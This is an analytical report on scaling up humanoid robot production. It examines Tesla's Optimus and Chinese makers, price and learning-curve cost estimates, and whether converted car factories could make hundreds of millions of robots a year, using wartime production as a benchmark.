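In China, Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision Science & Technology opened a humanoid robot factory in the spring of 2026. Reid (2026), in *China's new factory is producing one humanoid robot every 30 minutes*, gives its capacity as 10,000 robots a year. The two figures are consistent, since building 10,000 robots at that rate would take 5,000 hours, or about two eight-hour shifts a day, six days a week. But both describe what the line can do. Like Willow Run's bomber an hour, the half-hourly rate doesn't show how many machines leave the factory in a year, and Reid gives no delivery figures.

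Leju handles the design and software while Dongfang runs production, much as small ventilator firms relied on larger manufacturers in 2020. Each robot passes through 24 stages and 77 inspections, and the line can switch between models without shutting down. That could be useful while designs are still changing, because the factory would scrap less equipment when a new model arrived. But the planned output is small, at 10,000 robots a year. That is about 190 a week, less than Tesla was reportedly making in August.

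Unitree, another Chinese company, has shipped thousands of robots, according to *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Opinión. In its stock-market listing documents, Unitree named Tesla as a direct competitor because of Tesla's experience of large-scale production and control over its supply chain. But Unitree reached that number before Tesla had started its high-volume line, so experience of making cars has not so far been necessary at this scale, though it may matter more for the next hundredfold increase.

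| Factory or company | Planned capacity per year | Stated target | Reported output or deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million | 5,000 or 10,000 robots in 2025; about 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | several hundred a week in August 2026; outside deliveries not yet started |
| Tesla, Texas | 10 million in the long term | large-scale production from about summer 2027 | factory under construction |
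| Leju and Dongfang | 10,000 | one robot every 30 minutes | not given |
| Unitree | not given | not given | thousands shipped in total |

Lambert thinks the Chinese car maker XPeng and Boston Dynamics, which belongs to Hyundai, are at least as far along as Tesla, though they face the same difficulties with hands, durability and AI.

A humanoid robot from the American company Figure worked for eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and helped build more than 30,000 vehicles, according to La Opinión. This is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration video, because the robot had to keep up with a working production line. But a robot that repeats a few tasks at one station could still be far from replacing the people around it, and a trial at one plant creates little demand for a factory built to make a million robots.

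### Why output is still low

Factory space does not currently limit Tesla. The company had cleared the floor by early July and installed most of the new line by October. It could also afford the work, although the expense was large. According to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), it expected to invest a total of more than $25 billion in robots, self-driving taxis and other projects in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Its third-quarter profit fell 43 per cent from a year earlier, partly because of this spending. Public money paid for most of the wartime conversion, whereas Tesla's shareholders bear the risk that the robots won't sell. Few other car makers could spend as freely on a product without customers.

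Parts are a more serious constraint. In July Musk said that Optimus had no existing supply chain, whereas the case for converting car plants assumes that cars and robots use similar components. Tesla had to find or develop suppliers for the robot's parts, or make them itself. The robot has about 10,000 different parts, and Tesla's suppliers struggled to maintain quality as orders grew. Workers also found misaligned parts on the assembly line.

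Musk's admission is fairly credible because he usually has more reason to reassure investors, though he could be exaggerating how new the parts are to excuse a slow ramp-up. Car suppliers can still be useful for making robots. In September Tesla approved Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, three Chinese companies that also make car parts, for mass production of Optimus components, Teslarati reported. The companies and their engineers can move between the two products even if they have to design new parts and buy new tools.

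The hand is the hardest part to get right. Its fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant wear, and a robot's skin doesn't heal. Tesla's engineers also worry about the reliability of its custom gears. Musk said in October that the company still had to make sure a robot would not wear out after a month. If robots lasted only a month, a factory making 20,000 a week could never keep 90,000 in service.

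Some shortages could affect both cars and robots. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian report on the October call, lists limits on Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets, which many electric cars also need for their motors, among the unsolved problems. Optimus is due to get a new Tesla chip, the AI5, around April 2027, and Tesla plans to put the same chip in its cars. Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, are building their own chip plant in Texas, but it is not due to start mass production until 2028. Shared parts make it easier to convert a car supplier, but they also mean that robots and cars need the same scarce supplies.

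Like Ford at Willow Run, Tesla is setting up a complete production line while the design is still changing, which is why Musk expects the ramp-up to take at least a year. Lambert relays a report that the version Tesla was building in September was not the one it planned to sell, which had to pass stricter durability tests. In October Tesla nevertheless claimed to have proved its manufacturing process suitable for a commercial product. Both claims can be true if the final robot differs only slightly, but a redesigned hand or set of gears could make some of the new equipment useless.

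Software may be an even tighter limit, because it determines what the robots can do. Those in Tesla's factories do specific, programmed tasks in areas where people supervise them. In July Musk said that no humanoid could yet do generalised tasks, meaning a wide range of jobs without separate programming for each. He had an interest in belittling his rivals, but his claim also covered Tesla's own robot, Optimus. In October he promised that within a month or two he would release a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance.

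Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars, but it has no comparable fleet of robots to learn from. It therefore plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. This gives Tesla a reason to build some robots before they are useful, but the Fremont line, at its full rate of a million a year, could supply the whole academy in about a week. Until the software improves, there is no obvious use for the rest of the line's output.

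Tesla isn't trying to sell its robots yet, so a lack of orders hasn't limited production. It has published no price, and it plans to start with industrial customers whose work is dangerous, repetitive or continuous. Nobody outside the company therefore knows how many firms would buy a robot that worked reliably at a few tasks. During the war, by contrast, the armed forces could use a new bomber as soon as they had a crew for it. Tesla could run its factory much faster once it has a durable robot and enough work for it.

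## How far would robot prices fall as output grows?

If each doubling of output cut costs by 20 per cent, as Todd assumes, a robot that costs $100,000 today would cost about $10,700 after ten doublings. The result depends heavily on that percentage, which nobody has measured reliably for humanoids. If experience accounts for only half of the fall, as the wartime data suggest, ten doublings would bring the cost down to about $33,000. At either price, a robot could undercut human wages if it worked reliably for years.

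### What humanoids cost now

Companies already sell humanoids for far less than $100,000, but the cheapest are small machines that few buyers use for work. Most of the Chinese prices in the table come from ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the price of Unitree's G1, and *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, gives the price of its H2. The NEO and Optimus figures come from IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). The price of Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, is an average based on orders for about 1,000 robots worth more than $300 million, as reported in *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事* (陈, 2026).

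| Robot | Description | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | consumer model | 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) |
| Unitree R1 | Unitree's cheapest humanoid | from 26,900 yuan (about $4,000) |
| Unitree G1 | child-sized | about $13,500 |
| Astribot T1 | industrial model | from 89,900 yuan (about $13,300) |
| 1X NEO | home robot, on pre-order | $20,000, or $499 a month |
| Unitree H2 | full-sized | $29,900 |
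| Leju Kuavo | average selling price in 2025 | 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) |
| Agility Digit | warehouse robot | more than $300,000 |
| Tesla Optimus | not yet on sale | target of $20,000 to $30,000 |

Digit is the best guide to the price of a humanoid that can do a paid job, because it already moves goods in warehouses. Its orders run over several years, so the price may include software and maintenance. Unitree, by contrast, earned 74 per cent of its humanoid revenue from research and education in the first nine months of 2025, and only 9 per cent from industrial use, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). A robot that often needs help is acceptable in a laboratory but not in a warehouse. The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing to* (2026) notes that humanoids still struggle with dexterity, reliability and long periods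 of unsupervised work.

List prices are also a poor guide to production costs. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72 per cent, from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Over the same period, the average cost of making one fell by only 15 per cent, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan (about $9,200).

Unitree cut its prices mainly by accepting a smaller margin. Its gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after production costs, fell from 88 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2025, according to 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*. Prices can't keep falling this way once the margin reaches zero. Unitree also switched from mostly selling the full-sized H1 to selling the smaller G1, which costs less to make.

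### Todd's estimate

Todd starts from a cost of $100,000 per robot and an output of about 10,000 a year. Forethought gives a range of $30,000 to $150,000 for what humanoids cost to produce. Todd takes his 20 per cent from solar power and says that estimates for other industries run from 5 to 40 per cent. A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings, so

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

Todd rounds this to $10,000, roughly what it costs to make a car. He argues that a humanoid needs about a tenth of a car's materials, so it could eventually cost a tenth as much, or $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 to allow for the parts that control fine movement.

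Ten doublings would raise output only to about 10 million robots a year. Todd thinks converted car factories could make a billion a year, which would take 16.6 doublings in all. If each doubling cut the cost by 20 per cent, a robot would then cost about $2,500. The estimate based on weight is similar at that scale, but applying both reductions in full would probably count some of the same savings twice.

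The starting price matters as much as the later savings. Ten doublings from Digit's $300,000 would lead to about $32,000.

### Yearly output or cumulative production?

Todd applies the 20 per cent fall to each doubling of yearly output, but Wright's law applies it to each doubling of cumulative production. The two methods give the same result if output has always doubled at the same pace. Suppose the industry made 10,000 robots this year, 5,000 last year, 2,500 the year before and so on, for a total of about 20,000. If output doubles every year for another ten years, the total rises to about 20.5 million, so it also doubles ten times.

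If the past total were 100,000, the same growth would amount to only 7.7 doublings, and the robot would cost about $18,000.

It isn't obvious which robots to count in past output. Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids and 33,294 four-legged robots between 2023 and 2025 (Xinhua, *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*, 2026). The company designs and builds most of its components itself (ChinaTalk, *Unitree Goes Public*, 2026), so some of what it learned from the four-legged robots probably helps it make humanoids. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, building another million humanoids would cut the cost of each one by 81 per cent if only past humanoids count, but by 65 per cent if the four-legged robots count fully too.

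A faster build-up leaves less time to gain experience. If output grew tenfold a year, the industry would reach 10 million robots a year in three years instead of ten, but it would have built only about 11 million in total by then. Starting from the same 20,000 robots, the cost per robot would be about $13,100.

### How much depends on the learning rate

The table shows what a $100,000 robot would cost at different learning rates, after ten doublings and after the 16.6 needed to reach a billion robots a year. It uses Todd's shortcut.

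| Fall in cost per doubling | After 10 doublings | After 16.6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $59,900 | $42,700 |
| 10 per cent | $34,900 | $17,400 |
| 20 per cent | $10,700 | $2,500 |
| 40 per cent | $600 | $21 |
| 50 per cent | $98 | $1 |

The 50 per cent figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest. Forethought includes it in a table of learning rates but warns that ARK doesn't provide its raw data. Forethought also says it has no trustworthy figures for robots. Costs might halve with each of the first few doublings of output, but they can't halve 16 times, since a robot's metal alone costs more than a dollar.

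Forethought's figures for other sectors fit Todd's assumption better. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of cumulative output, a learning rate of 21 per cent. In a group of mostly electrical industries, they halve after two to five doublings, a learning rate of 13 to 29 per cent.

Individual products vary much more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates rates for 51 technologies. Its results imply rates of 47 per cent for hard disks, 44 per cent for transistors, 23 per cent for solar panels and 5 per cent for wind turbines. The 51 technologies don't include robots, batteries or electric motors, which would be the closest comparisons for a humanoid.

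Unitree's own record is too short to provide the missing evidence. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) reports that the company earned 2.97 million yuan from humanoids in 2023, which at that year's average price means it sold about five. Over the ten doublings from five to 5,632, its average price fell by about 12 per cent per doubling, but its average cost fell by less than 2 per cent. A curve fitted to prices would therefore show much faster learning than one fitted to costs. The cost figure isn't a reliable learning rate either, because five early robots are a poor baseline and the models changed.

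The figures for Unitree's four-legged robots are more encouraging. Their unit cost fell by 46 per cent between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, from 22,300 to 12,100 yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *宇树科技IPO过会，哪些大佬赢麻了？* (2026). At a learning rate of 20 per cent, cumulative production would have to grow almost sevenfold to lower the unit cost that much. That seems possible because sales were rising quickly, though a change in the mix of models could also have lowered the average.

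Only about half of the wartime fall in cost was linked to experience, which suggests a lower learning rate for experience alone. Halving the exponent in Wright's law reduces a 20 per cent learning rate to 10.6 per cent. At that rate, ten doublings of cumulative output would bring the cost down to about $33,000. That figure is this report's own calculation from Todd's assumptions and the wartime result.

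Any further fall would depend on how long the build-up took. If costs fell by another 10.6 per cent a year, the robot would still cost $10,700 if the ten doublings took ten years, but about $23,000 if they took three. A rapid conversion of car plants would therefore produce many robots before they became as cheap as Todd expects.

### How well experience curves have predicted costs

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues also tested how well experience curves forecast costs outside the data used to fit them. For each technology, they fitted the curve to a few years of data, usually enough for five yearly changes, and used it to predict later costs. They repeated this from every possible starting year. Their forecasts used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not know.

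Even with this help, the experience curve was only slightly more accurate than a simple trend that assumed costs would fall by the same percentage every year. The two methods made similar predictions because production of most of these technologies grew fairly steadily. An earlier study by Alberth (2008) found experience curves far more accurate than a time trend, but the larger test doesn't support that finding.

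The errors also grow quickly with the length of the forecast. If production keeps growing at its past rate, a simple version of the study's formula gives

typical error = *σ* × √(*t* + *t*² ÷ *m*)

where *σ* measures how much costs jump about from year to year, *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the data. The error is in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.69 means a factor of two. For solar panels *σ* was 0.145. A ten-year forecast from five yearly changes would then have a typical error of 0.79, or a factor of 2.2. If robot costs were as erratic as solar costs, a forecast of $10,700 would mean roughly $4,900 to $23,700, with about a one-in-three chance of falling outside that range.

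This probably overstates how far robot prices would fall. The researchers chose technologies whose costs had clearly improved, many of them from published studies of experience curves, so products that never became cheaper were less likely to be included. The data also reflect steady peacetime growth, which is a poor guide to how costs would change in a crash programme.

### Would better engineers make the curve steeper?

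People who expect AI systems to design and run factories disagree about how this would change the learning curve. Some argue that if an AI system learned ten times as much from each robot as human engineers do, the effect would be like having ten times the experience, or 3.3 extra doublings. This would reduce the cost once by 52 per cent, and each later doubling would still save 20 per cent. Todd's $10,700 would become about $5,100.

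Others expect each doubling of output to cut costs by a larger percentage. If the learning rate rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the cost would fall to about $2,800 after ten doublings. As output grows further, the cost would fall proportionally further below the cost with the one-time gain. After 16.6 doublings, it would be about $270, compared with $1,200 with the one-time gain.

Critics of a permanently steeper curve object that the AI system's advantage would have to keep growing, from learning perhaps ten times as much per robot at first to more than a thousand times as much eventually. Defenders reply that this can happen when less capable engineers get stuck. A modern engineer can calculate how strong a rope bridge needs to be and build it correctly the first time, whereas ancient builders might have failed a thousand times first. A factory run by ten-year-olds might never produce a working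 robot, however many it tried to build. The critics accept that people can get stuck, but they think this limits how far people can follow the curve and doesn't show that AI systems would follow a steeper one.

The shipyards offer some evidence about human engineers. Searle found that costs fell faster at some yards than at others, which suggests that management may affect the learning rate. But an average yard's cumulative output doubled only about seven times while it was building Liberty ships. Over such a short run, a one-time gain from better methods could look like a faster learning rate.

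### Materials and weight

Wright's law sets no lower limit on cost, but a robot can't cost less for long than the materials in it. A simple correction is to apply the learning rate only to the part of the cost above a fixed floor. With a floor of $2,000, chosen for illustration, ten doublings of output at a 20 per cent learning rate bring the cost to about $12,500 instead of $10,700, so the floor makes little difference. At a 50 per cent learning rate, they bring it to about $2,100 instead of $98.

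Materials get cheaper too, but slowly. In the data of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, the price of primary aluminium fell by about 13 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. The world has already made so much aluminium that robot production would take a long time to double the total. In the short run, a rush to build robots could even raise prices, since Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and other physical goods.

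Something similar applies to finished components. Guo Tao, a researcher quoted by ECNS, says that electric-car suppliers can already provide more than half of a humanoid's core components. This helps keep robots cheap now, but it also means that output of some parts has already doubled many times. If half the cost of a $100,000 robot came from parts that got no cheaper, and the cost of the rest fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of output, the robot would still cost about $55,000 after ten doublings. That is an extreme case, because large orders would lower the price of most parts.

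Todd's argument from weight holds better for the cost of materials than for the cost of precise parts. By his figures, a robot weighs 80 kilograms and a car 1,500, so the robot needs closer to a twentieth of a car's materials than a tenth. But a car that costs $10,000 to make costs less than $7 per kilogram, whereas Unitree's 70-kilogram H2 sells for about $430 per kilogram. Even Tesla's lowest target price comes to about $350 per kilogram, 14 times Todd's final figure. Much of the difference could be profit and the cost of small-scale production. The rest comes from parts such as hands, sensors and precise gears, which can be expensive even when they are light.

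Binder also compares robots with cars, but expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars if made in similar numbers to cars. That is roughly ten or more times Todd's final figure, and it is easier to reconcile with current prices.

### Cost per hour of work

Robots could compete with people even if their prices fell less than Todd expects. If a robot works around the clock for three years, as he assumes, its purchase price comes to $3.80 an hour for a $100,000 robot, $1.26 for a $33,000 robot and 41 cents for a $10,700 robot. He estimates that maintenance would add about the same amount again, and electricity 3 cents an hour. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects this to become negligible within six years.

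A robot's lifespan can matter more than its price. A $10,700 robot that wore out after a month would cost almost $15 an hour, about four times as much as a $100,000 robot that lasted three years. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. If it broke down beyond repair after four weeks, it would never pay for itself.

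## How many robots could converted car factories make?

Judged by weight, the world's car factories could make about 840 million robots a year. Other measures of the same factories mostly give 13 million to 320 million. If robot output instead grew from today's level as fast as American weapons output did during the war, it would reach 250,000 to 1.4 million a year after three to five years.

### Todd's estimate and its source

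Todd starts from world production of about 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each. He assumes that converted factories could make half that weight in robots, which he calls 50 per cent conversion efficiency, and that a robot weighs 80 kilograms:

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounds this to a billion and suggests that factories might reach it "perhaps in under five years".

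Carl Shulman, whom Todd credits, had described the idea in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that makers of industrial robots produce a few hundred thousand machines a year and earn tens of billions of dollars, while the car industry makes over 60 million cars and earns more than $2 trillion. If the car industry could produce the same weight in robots as it now does in cars, he said, that would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year. Reaching 10 billion would take an industry ten times as large.

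The two estimates agree partly by luck. Todd counts 50 per cent more cars than Shulman but then halves the result, while Shulman allows for no loss in conversion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) repeats Todd's reasoning in a simpler form: a billion robots is about ten times the number of cars made each year, but a car is about ten times as heavy as a robot. By Todd's figures, a car is nearly 19 times as heavy as a robot, so a billion robots would weigh about 60 per cent as much as a year's cars.

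The number and weight of cars are fairly safe inputs, and the assumed robot weight of 80 kilograms is close to that of Unitree's full-sized H2. The conversion efficiency is the weak input, because Todd offers no evidence for it. In the online discussion of his essay, he agreed that someone should work it out properly and asked readers who knew about manufacturing to help.

He doesn't calculate the five years either, but the figure is reasonable for a single plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Their example is a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, a much smaller change than switching from cars to robots. But even if conversion took 23 months, as it did for wartime engine plants, three years would remain for the rest. Conversion would save little time in China, where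 a new factory can be built in 6 to 9 months.

### Objections and Todd's replies

Some readers objected that not every car plant would convert, since people would still want cars and would pay more for them as they became scarce. Todd replied that half the plants could still make about half a billion robots, and that a factor of two hardly matters in an estimate meant to be right only to the nearest factor of ten.

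Others pointed out that a robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, so each kilogram needs more machine time. Todd agreed that he should have allowed a factor of two for this. He also thought lighter parts might be easier to make, many robots would weigh less than 100 kilograms, and some would not be humanoid.

Either concession alone leaves his conclusion more or less intact, but together they cut 840 million robots to 210 million. That is still an enormous number, though it is closer to 100 million than to a billion.

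Another objection was that batteries for a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's current lithium output. This looks too pessimistic. Todd says Tesla's Optimus uses about 0.3 kilowatts, so an eight-hour battery would hold 2.4 kilowatt-hours, and a billion batteries would hold 2.4 billion. Denain and Rivière put current battery output at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Robots would need ten times that only if each carried about 20 kilowatt-hours, enough to run for nearly three days. Even with two spare batteries per robot, a billion robots would need less than four times today's output. That would still be a large expansion, although car plants that stopped making electric cars would free some batteries.

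A reader of Todd's original post argued that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. A big car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, often spread over a region, and stops when one of them fails to deliver. The reader also thought robots were more like surgical robots or chip-making equipment than cars, because makers have to build them by hand and calibrate every joint. The reader expected the move from laboratory to factory to take 20 years.

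The point about suppliers is good, and the British ventilator programme supports it. The comparison with chip-making equipment seems exaggerated, because the reader had in mind machines that cost $3 million and robots with 240 separate joint movements. Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500, and WardsAuto reports that Schaeffler, a car supplier that also makes parts for humanoids, says each robot needs about 28 actuators.

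### Measuring the same factories by cost, space, labour and parts

Weight is only one way to measure a factory's capacity. The table applies several others to the factories that now make 90 million cars, or to the industry's $2 trillion of revenue. All the results except Todd's figure are calculated from the inputs shown.

| Measure | Main assumption | Robots per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, as Todd calculates it | half the weight of today's cars | 840 million |
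| Weight, with both of his concessions | half the plants, twice the work per kilogram | 210 million |
| Floor space | 0.09 robots per square foot, against 0.1 cars | 81 million |
| Value | $2 trillion of robots at $30,000 each | 67 million |
| Assembly labour | 20 robots per worker | 13 to 20 million |
| Precision gears | today's entire world supply | 0.5 million |

Denain and Rivière based their floor-space figures on RoboFab, the factory where Agility Robotics makes its warehouse robot. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year, and they assumed it would reach 60 per cent of that target. At that rate, a square foot of factory yields about as many robots as cars, even though a robot is much smaller. The estimate depends on an untested plan, since RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. The estimate could also be too low for a mature factory, because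 nobody has yet tried hard to fit a robot line into a small space.

Shulman acknowledged that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but his figures for the car industry work out at about $22 per kilogram, while Unitree's H2 sells for about $430 per kilogram. To make a billion robots with $2 trillion of output, the industry would have to make each one for $2,000, which is Todd's estimate of what a robot might eventually cost. An estimate by value therefore reaches a billion only if the cost has already fallen that far.

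On the other hand, prices include profit, and a robot that sells for $30,000 could cost half as much to make. The same industry could then make twice as many. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), a consultancy report, forecasts a humanoid market of up to $4 trillion by 2050 and compares that with today's car industry. At $30,000 each, that would be at most about 130 million robots a year.

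The estimate based on labour is the lowest for the car plants themselves. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, or one for every 20 robots a year at its full target. Denain and Rivière's ratios for car plants imply that a worker produces around 90 to 140 cars a year. At RoboFab's planned rate, the people who now assemble 90 million cars a year could therefore assemble 13 to 20 million robots, and making 840 million would take 42 million workers. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need far fewer people per robot, and on their assumptions the same output would take 3 to 10 million workers. Factories can also hire more workers, as wartime plants did, so labour is less of a fixed limit than the table suggests.

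Parts are a harder limit in the short run. Each major joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The modest humanoid in Denain and Rivière's study uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build only 500,000 of these humanoids a year. Todd's 840 million would take nearly 1,700 times the present supply.

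Live in the Future's *Nobody Announced Enough Actuators* gives an even tighter limit. It puts world capacity for high-precision actuators at under 2 million a year, enough for about 70,000 robots at 28 each, while announced production targets would require more than 7 million by 2028. It doesn't specify which actuators it counts, so Denain and Rivière's more detailed inventory is the better guide. It also attributes to McKinsey an estimate that actuators make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. If so, an estimate of robot production that leaves out actuators omits about half of the robot's parts by cost.

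Todd's converted industry would have to make about nine robots, and so about 260 actuators, for every car it gave up. Whether car suppliers could make that many actuators matters far more than the weight of steel they handle.

### Testing the weight method on the war

Wartime production provides a check on the 50 per cent figure. If Todd's method works, the weight of cars American factories made before conversion should roughly predict the weight of weapons they made afterwards. The estimate below is this report's own and relies on several assumed weights.

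American plants sold 3.76 million cars and 1.06 million trucks in 1941, according to *1941 automobile industry* (2013). Unique Cars and Parts' *Car Spotters Guide USA 1941* gives almost the same numbers. A two-door sedan from a leading make weighed 2,700 pounds in 1935, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research. General Motors' booklet *Metallurgy and Wheels* says that an average car contained about a ton and a half of iron and steel, which made up over four-fifths of its weight. That implies a total weight of up to 3,750 pounds. If the cars and trucks sold in 1941 averaged 3,000 pounds, together they weighed about 14.5 billion pounds.

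Half that weight would have been enough for about 716,000 airframes of the average size built in 1944. The whole country built 95,272 military aircraft that year, mostly in plants that had not existed in 1939. Even Reuther had promised only 150,000 a year in his plan.

This comparison understates what conversion achieved, because airframe weight leaves out engines and the car industry was also making many other things. San Jose State University credits the industry with 2.6 million military trucks, over 600,000 jeeps, more than 49,000 tanks and 75 per cent of the country's aircraft engines. Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy* gives similar totals for trucks and tanks, and adds 27,000 aircraft. The next table converts these totals into rough figures for one year of full war production.

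| Product | Basis | Weight per year (billion lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks and jeeps | average from February 1942 to August 1945, at 7,000 and 2,500 lb each | 5.5 |
| Tanks | the industry's share of 1943 output, at 60,000 lb each | 1.0 |
| Airframes | about 40 per cent of the national weight in 1944 | 0.4 |
| Aircraft engines | average from February 1942 to August 1945, at 2,000 lb each | 0.3 |
| Total | | 7.2 |

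The 40 per cent figure combines the car companies' subcontracting work, which made up about 30 per cent of national airframe weight, with Willow Run's output of 92 million pounds in 1944.

The total is 50 per cent of the weight of the vehicles of 1941, exactly what Todd assumed. But trucks and jeeps, which car plants could build with little change, account for three-quarters of it. The tanks, airframes and engines together weighed only 12 per cent as much as the 1941 vehicles.

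That somewhat understates how well the car makers did, since trucks took up part of their capacity. If trucks and jeeps used capacity in proportion to their weight, 62 per cent of the industry's capacity was left for everything else, and it produced 19 per cent as much weight as it once had in cars. Replacing Todd's 50 per cent with 12 to 19 per cent gives about 200 to 320 million robots a year.

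The estimate could be too low or too high. It omits bombs, guns and shells, which were heavy, though a bomb casing is hardly comparable to a robot. It also includes output from new government-funded plants such as Willow Run and the Detroit tank arsenal, so these percentages overstate what converted plants alone made. Car makers also had many more workers during the war than before it, when Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit* counts about 500,000 in their factories.

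The prices of the time show why weight predicts so poorly. In 1941 cars sold wholesale for about 23 cents a pound. The aircraft programme cost almost $45 billion for 2.86 billion pounds of airframes and spare parts, according to *The Production Record*, or nearly $16 a pound. Engines and equipment account for some of that, but a pound of aircraft clearly took many times as much work as a pound of car. Today's humanoids cost about 20 times as much per kilogram as cars, so at current prices they look more like wartime aircraft than army trucks.

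In 1942 the car industry calculated that $14 billion of war orders was equivalent in value to 15 million cars and trucks, or three years of peacetime production, according to Time. These were orders rather than deliveries, but the claim illustrates how much bigger the war effort looks when measured by value instead of weight.

Estimating output by weight also means treating all materials as interchangeable. Before the war the car industry used 18 per cent of the country's steel but less than 10 per cent of its aluminium, so ending car production released plenty of steel but much less of the aluminium that aircraft makers needed most. Closing car lines today would similarly free steel and batteries, but few of the precision reducers that robots need.

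### What wartime growth rates imply

The table's growth-rate method multiplies the number of humanoids built in 2025, which Denain and Rivière estimate at 16,000, by the growth that American factories achieved in the war. It doesn't require an estimate of what a car plant can make. The five-year figure comes from the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945), which reports 143 military aircraft for all of January 1939 and twice that number every day in January 1944.

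| Wartime growth | Multiple | Years | Humanoids per year, starting from 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft, 1940 to 1944 | 16 | 4 | about 250,000 |
| Airframe weight, 1940 to 1944 | 42 | 4 | about 670,000 |
| Military aircraft, January 1939 to January 1944 | 62 | 5 | about 1 million |
| Tanks, 1940 to 1943 | 89 | 3 | about 1.4 million |

Daniel Kokotajlo gave a far higher estimate in his comment on Todd's essay. He imagined a repeat of the war, run by ordinary people, in which everyone believed that humanoid robots were the key to victory. After a quick look at the data, he thought combat aircraft production had grown tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. He suggested tenfold annual growth for robots "for a couple years", which he thought might take annual output from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

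Kokotajlo's total of a billion robots doesn't follow from his own description of the war. If output grows tenfold a year for two years and then doubles each year for three, it rises 800-fold, which turns 10,000 robots into 8 million. To reach a billion, tenfold annual growth would have to continue for all five years, which Todd thought sounded like a lot. Even measured by weight, aircraft output took two years to grow 12-fold. Kokotajlo offered his numbers as wild guesses, and he expected AI systems to speed things up, but the wartime record alone supports at most millions of robots in five years.

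In Todd's slower scenario, without car factories, production doubles every year and the scale-up would take 17 years. He treats growth of 30 per cent a year, which many large companies have sustained, as a lower bound. At that rate, the scale-up would take 44 years.

Denain and Rivière instead use the wartime record to estimate how much a sudden rise in demand increased an industry's existing growth rate. American fighter output, for example, was growing 1.25-fold a year before demand rose and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. For tanks, the rate rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. In their most comparable cases, the annual growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

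They then suppose that humanoid output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when it is doubling every nine months (growing 2.5-fold a year), and that robots suddenly become useful enough to replace workers. The shock would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, bringing output to roughly 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030.

This uses the precedent generously, because it adds a wartime acceleration to growth that is already unusually fast. Even the lower rate roughly matches the best single year of American aircraft production. Denain and Rivière reach lower figures after considering factories and parts. They regard 1.5 to 3 million a year as clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million as plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers.

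Forecasts that assume no emergency are even lower, at least for the next decade. Goldman Sachs expected shipments of 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). That forecast, made in January 2024, already looks low, because output that doubled every year from 2025 would pass it in 2032.

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model a scenario with a billion humanoids in use by 2050, based largely on a Morgan Stanley projection. Their timing implies that growth in the number in use would peak at about 100 million a year in the late 2040s. They note that the world already has about 1.7 billion motor vehicles. But vehicles last for many years, so factories can maintain that fleet by making around 90 million a year. If robots wore out after three years, as Todd assumes, maintaining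 a billion would take 333 million new ones every year.

### Why the two methods disagree

If robot production grew at the rate of wartime aircraft production, it would reach about a million robots a year after five years. Todd's estimate is more than 800 times that. The capacity method assumes that the car industry already has most of the buildings, machines and suppliers needed to make robots, so the only delay is the changeover. In the growth-rate method, robot makers have to expand from what they have now, and the size of the car industry does not affect the estimate.

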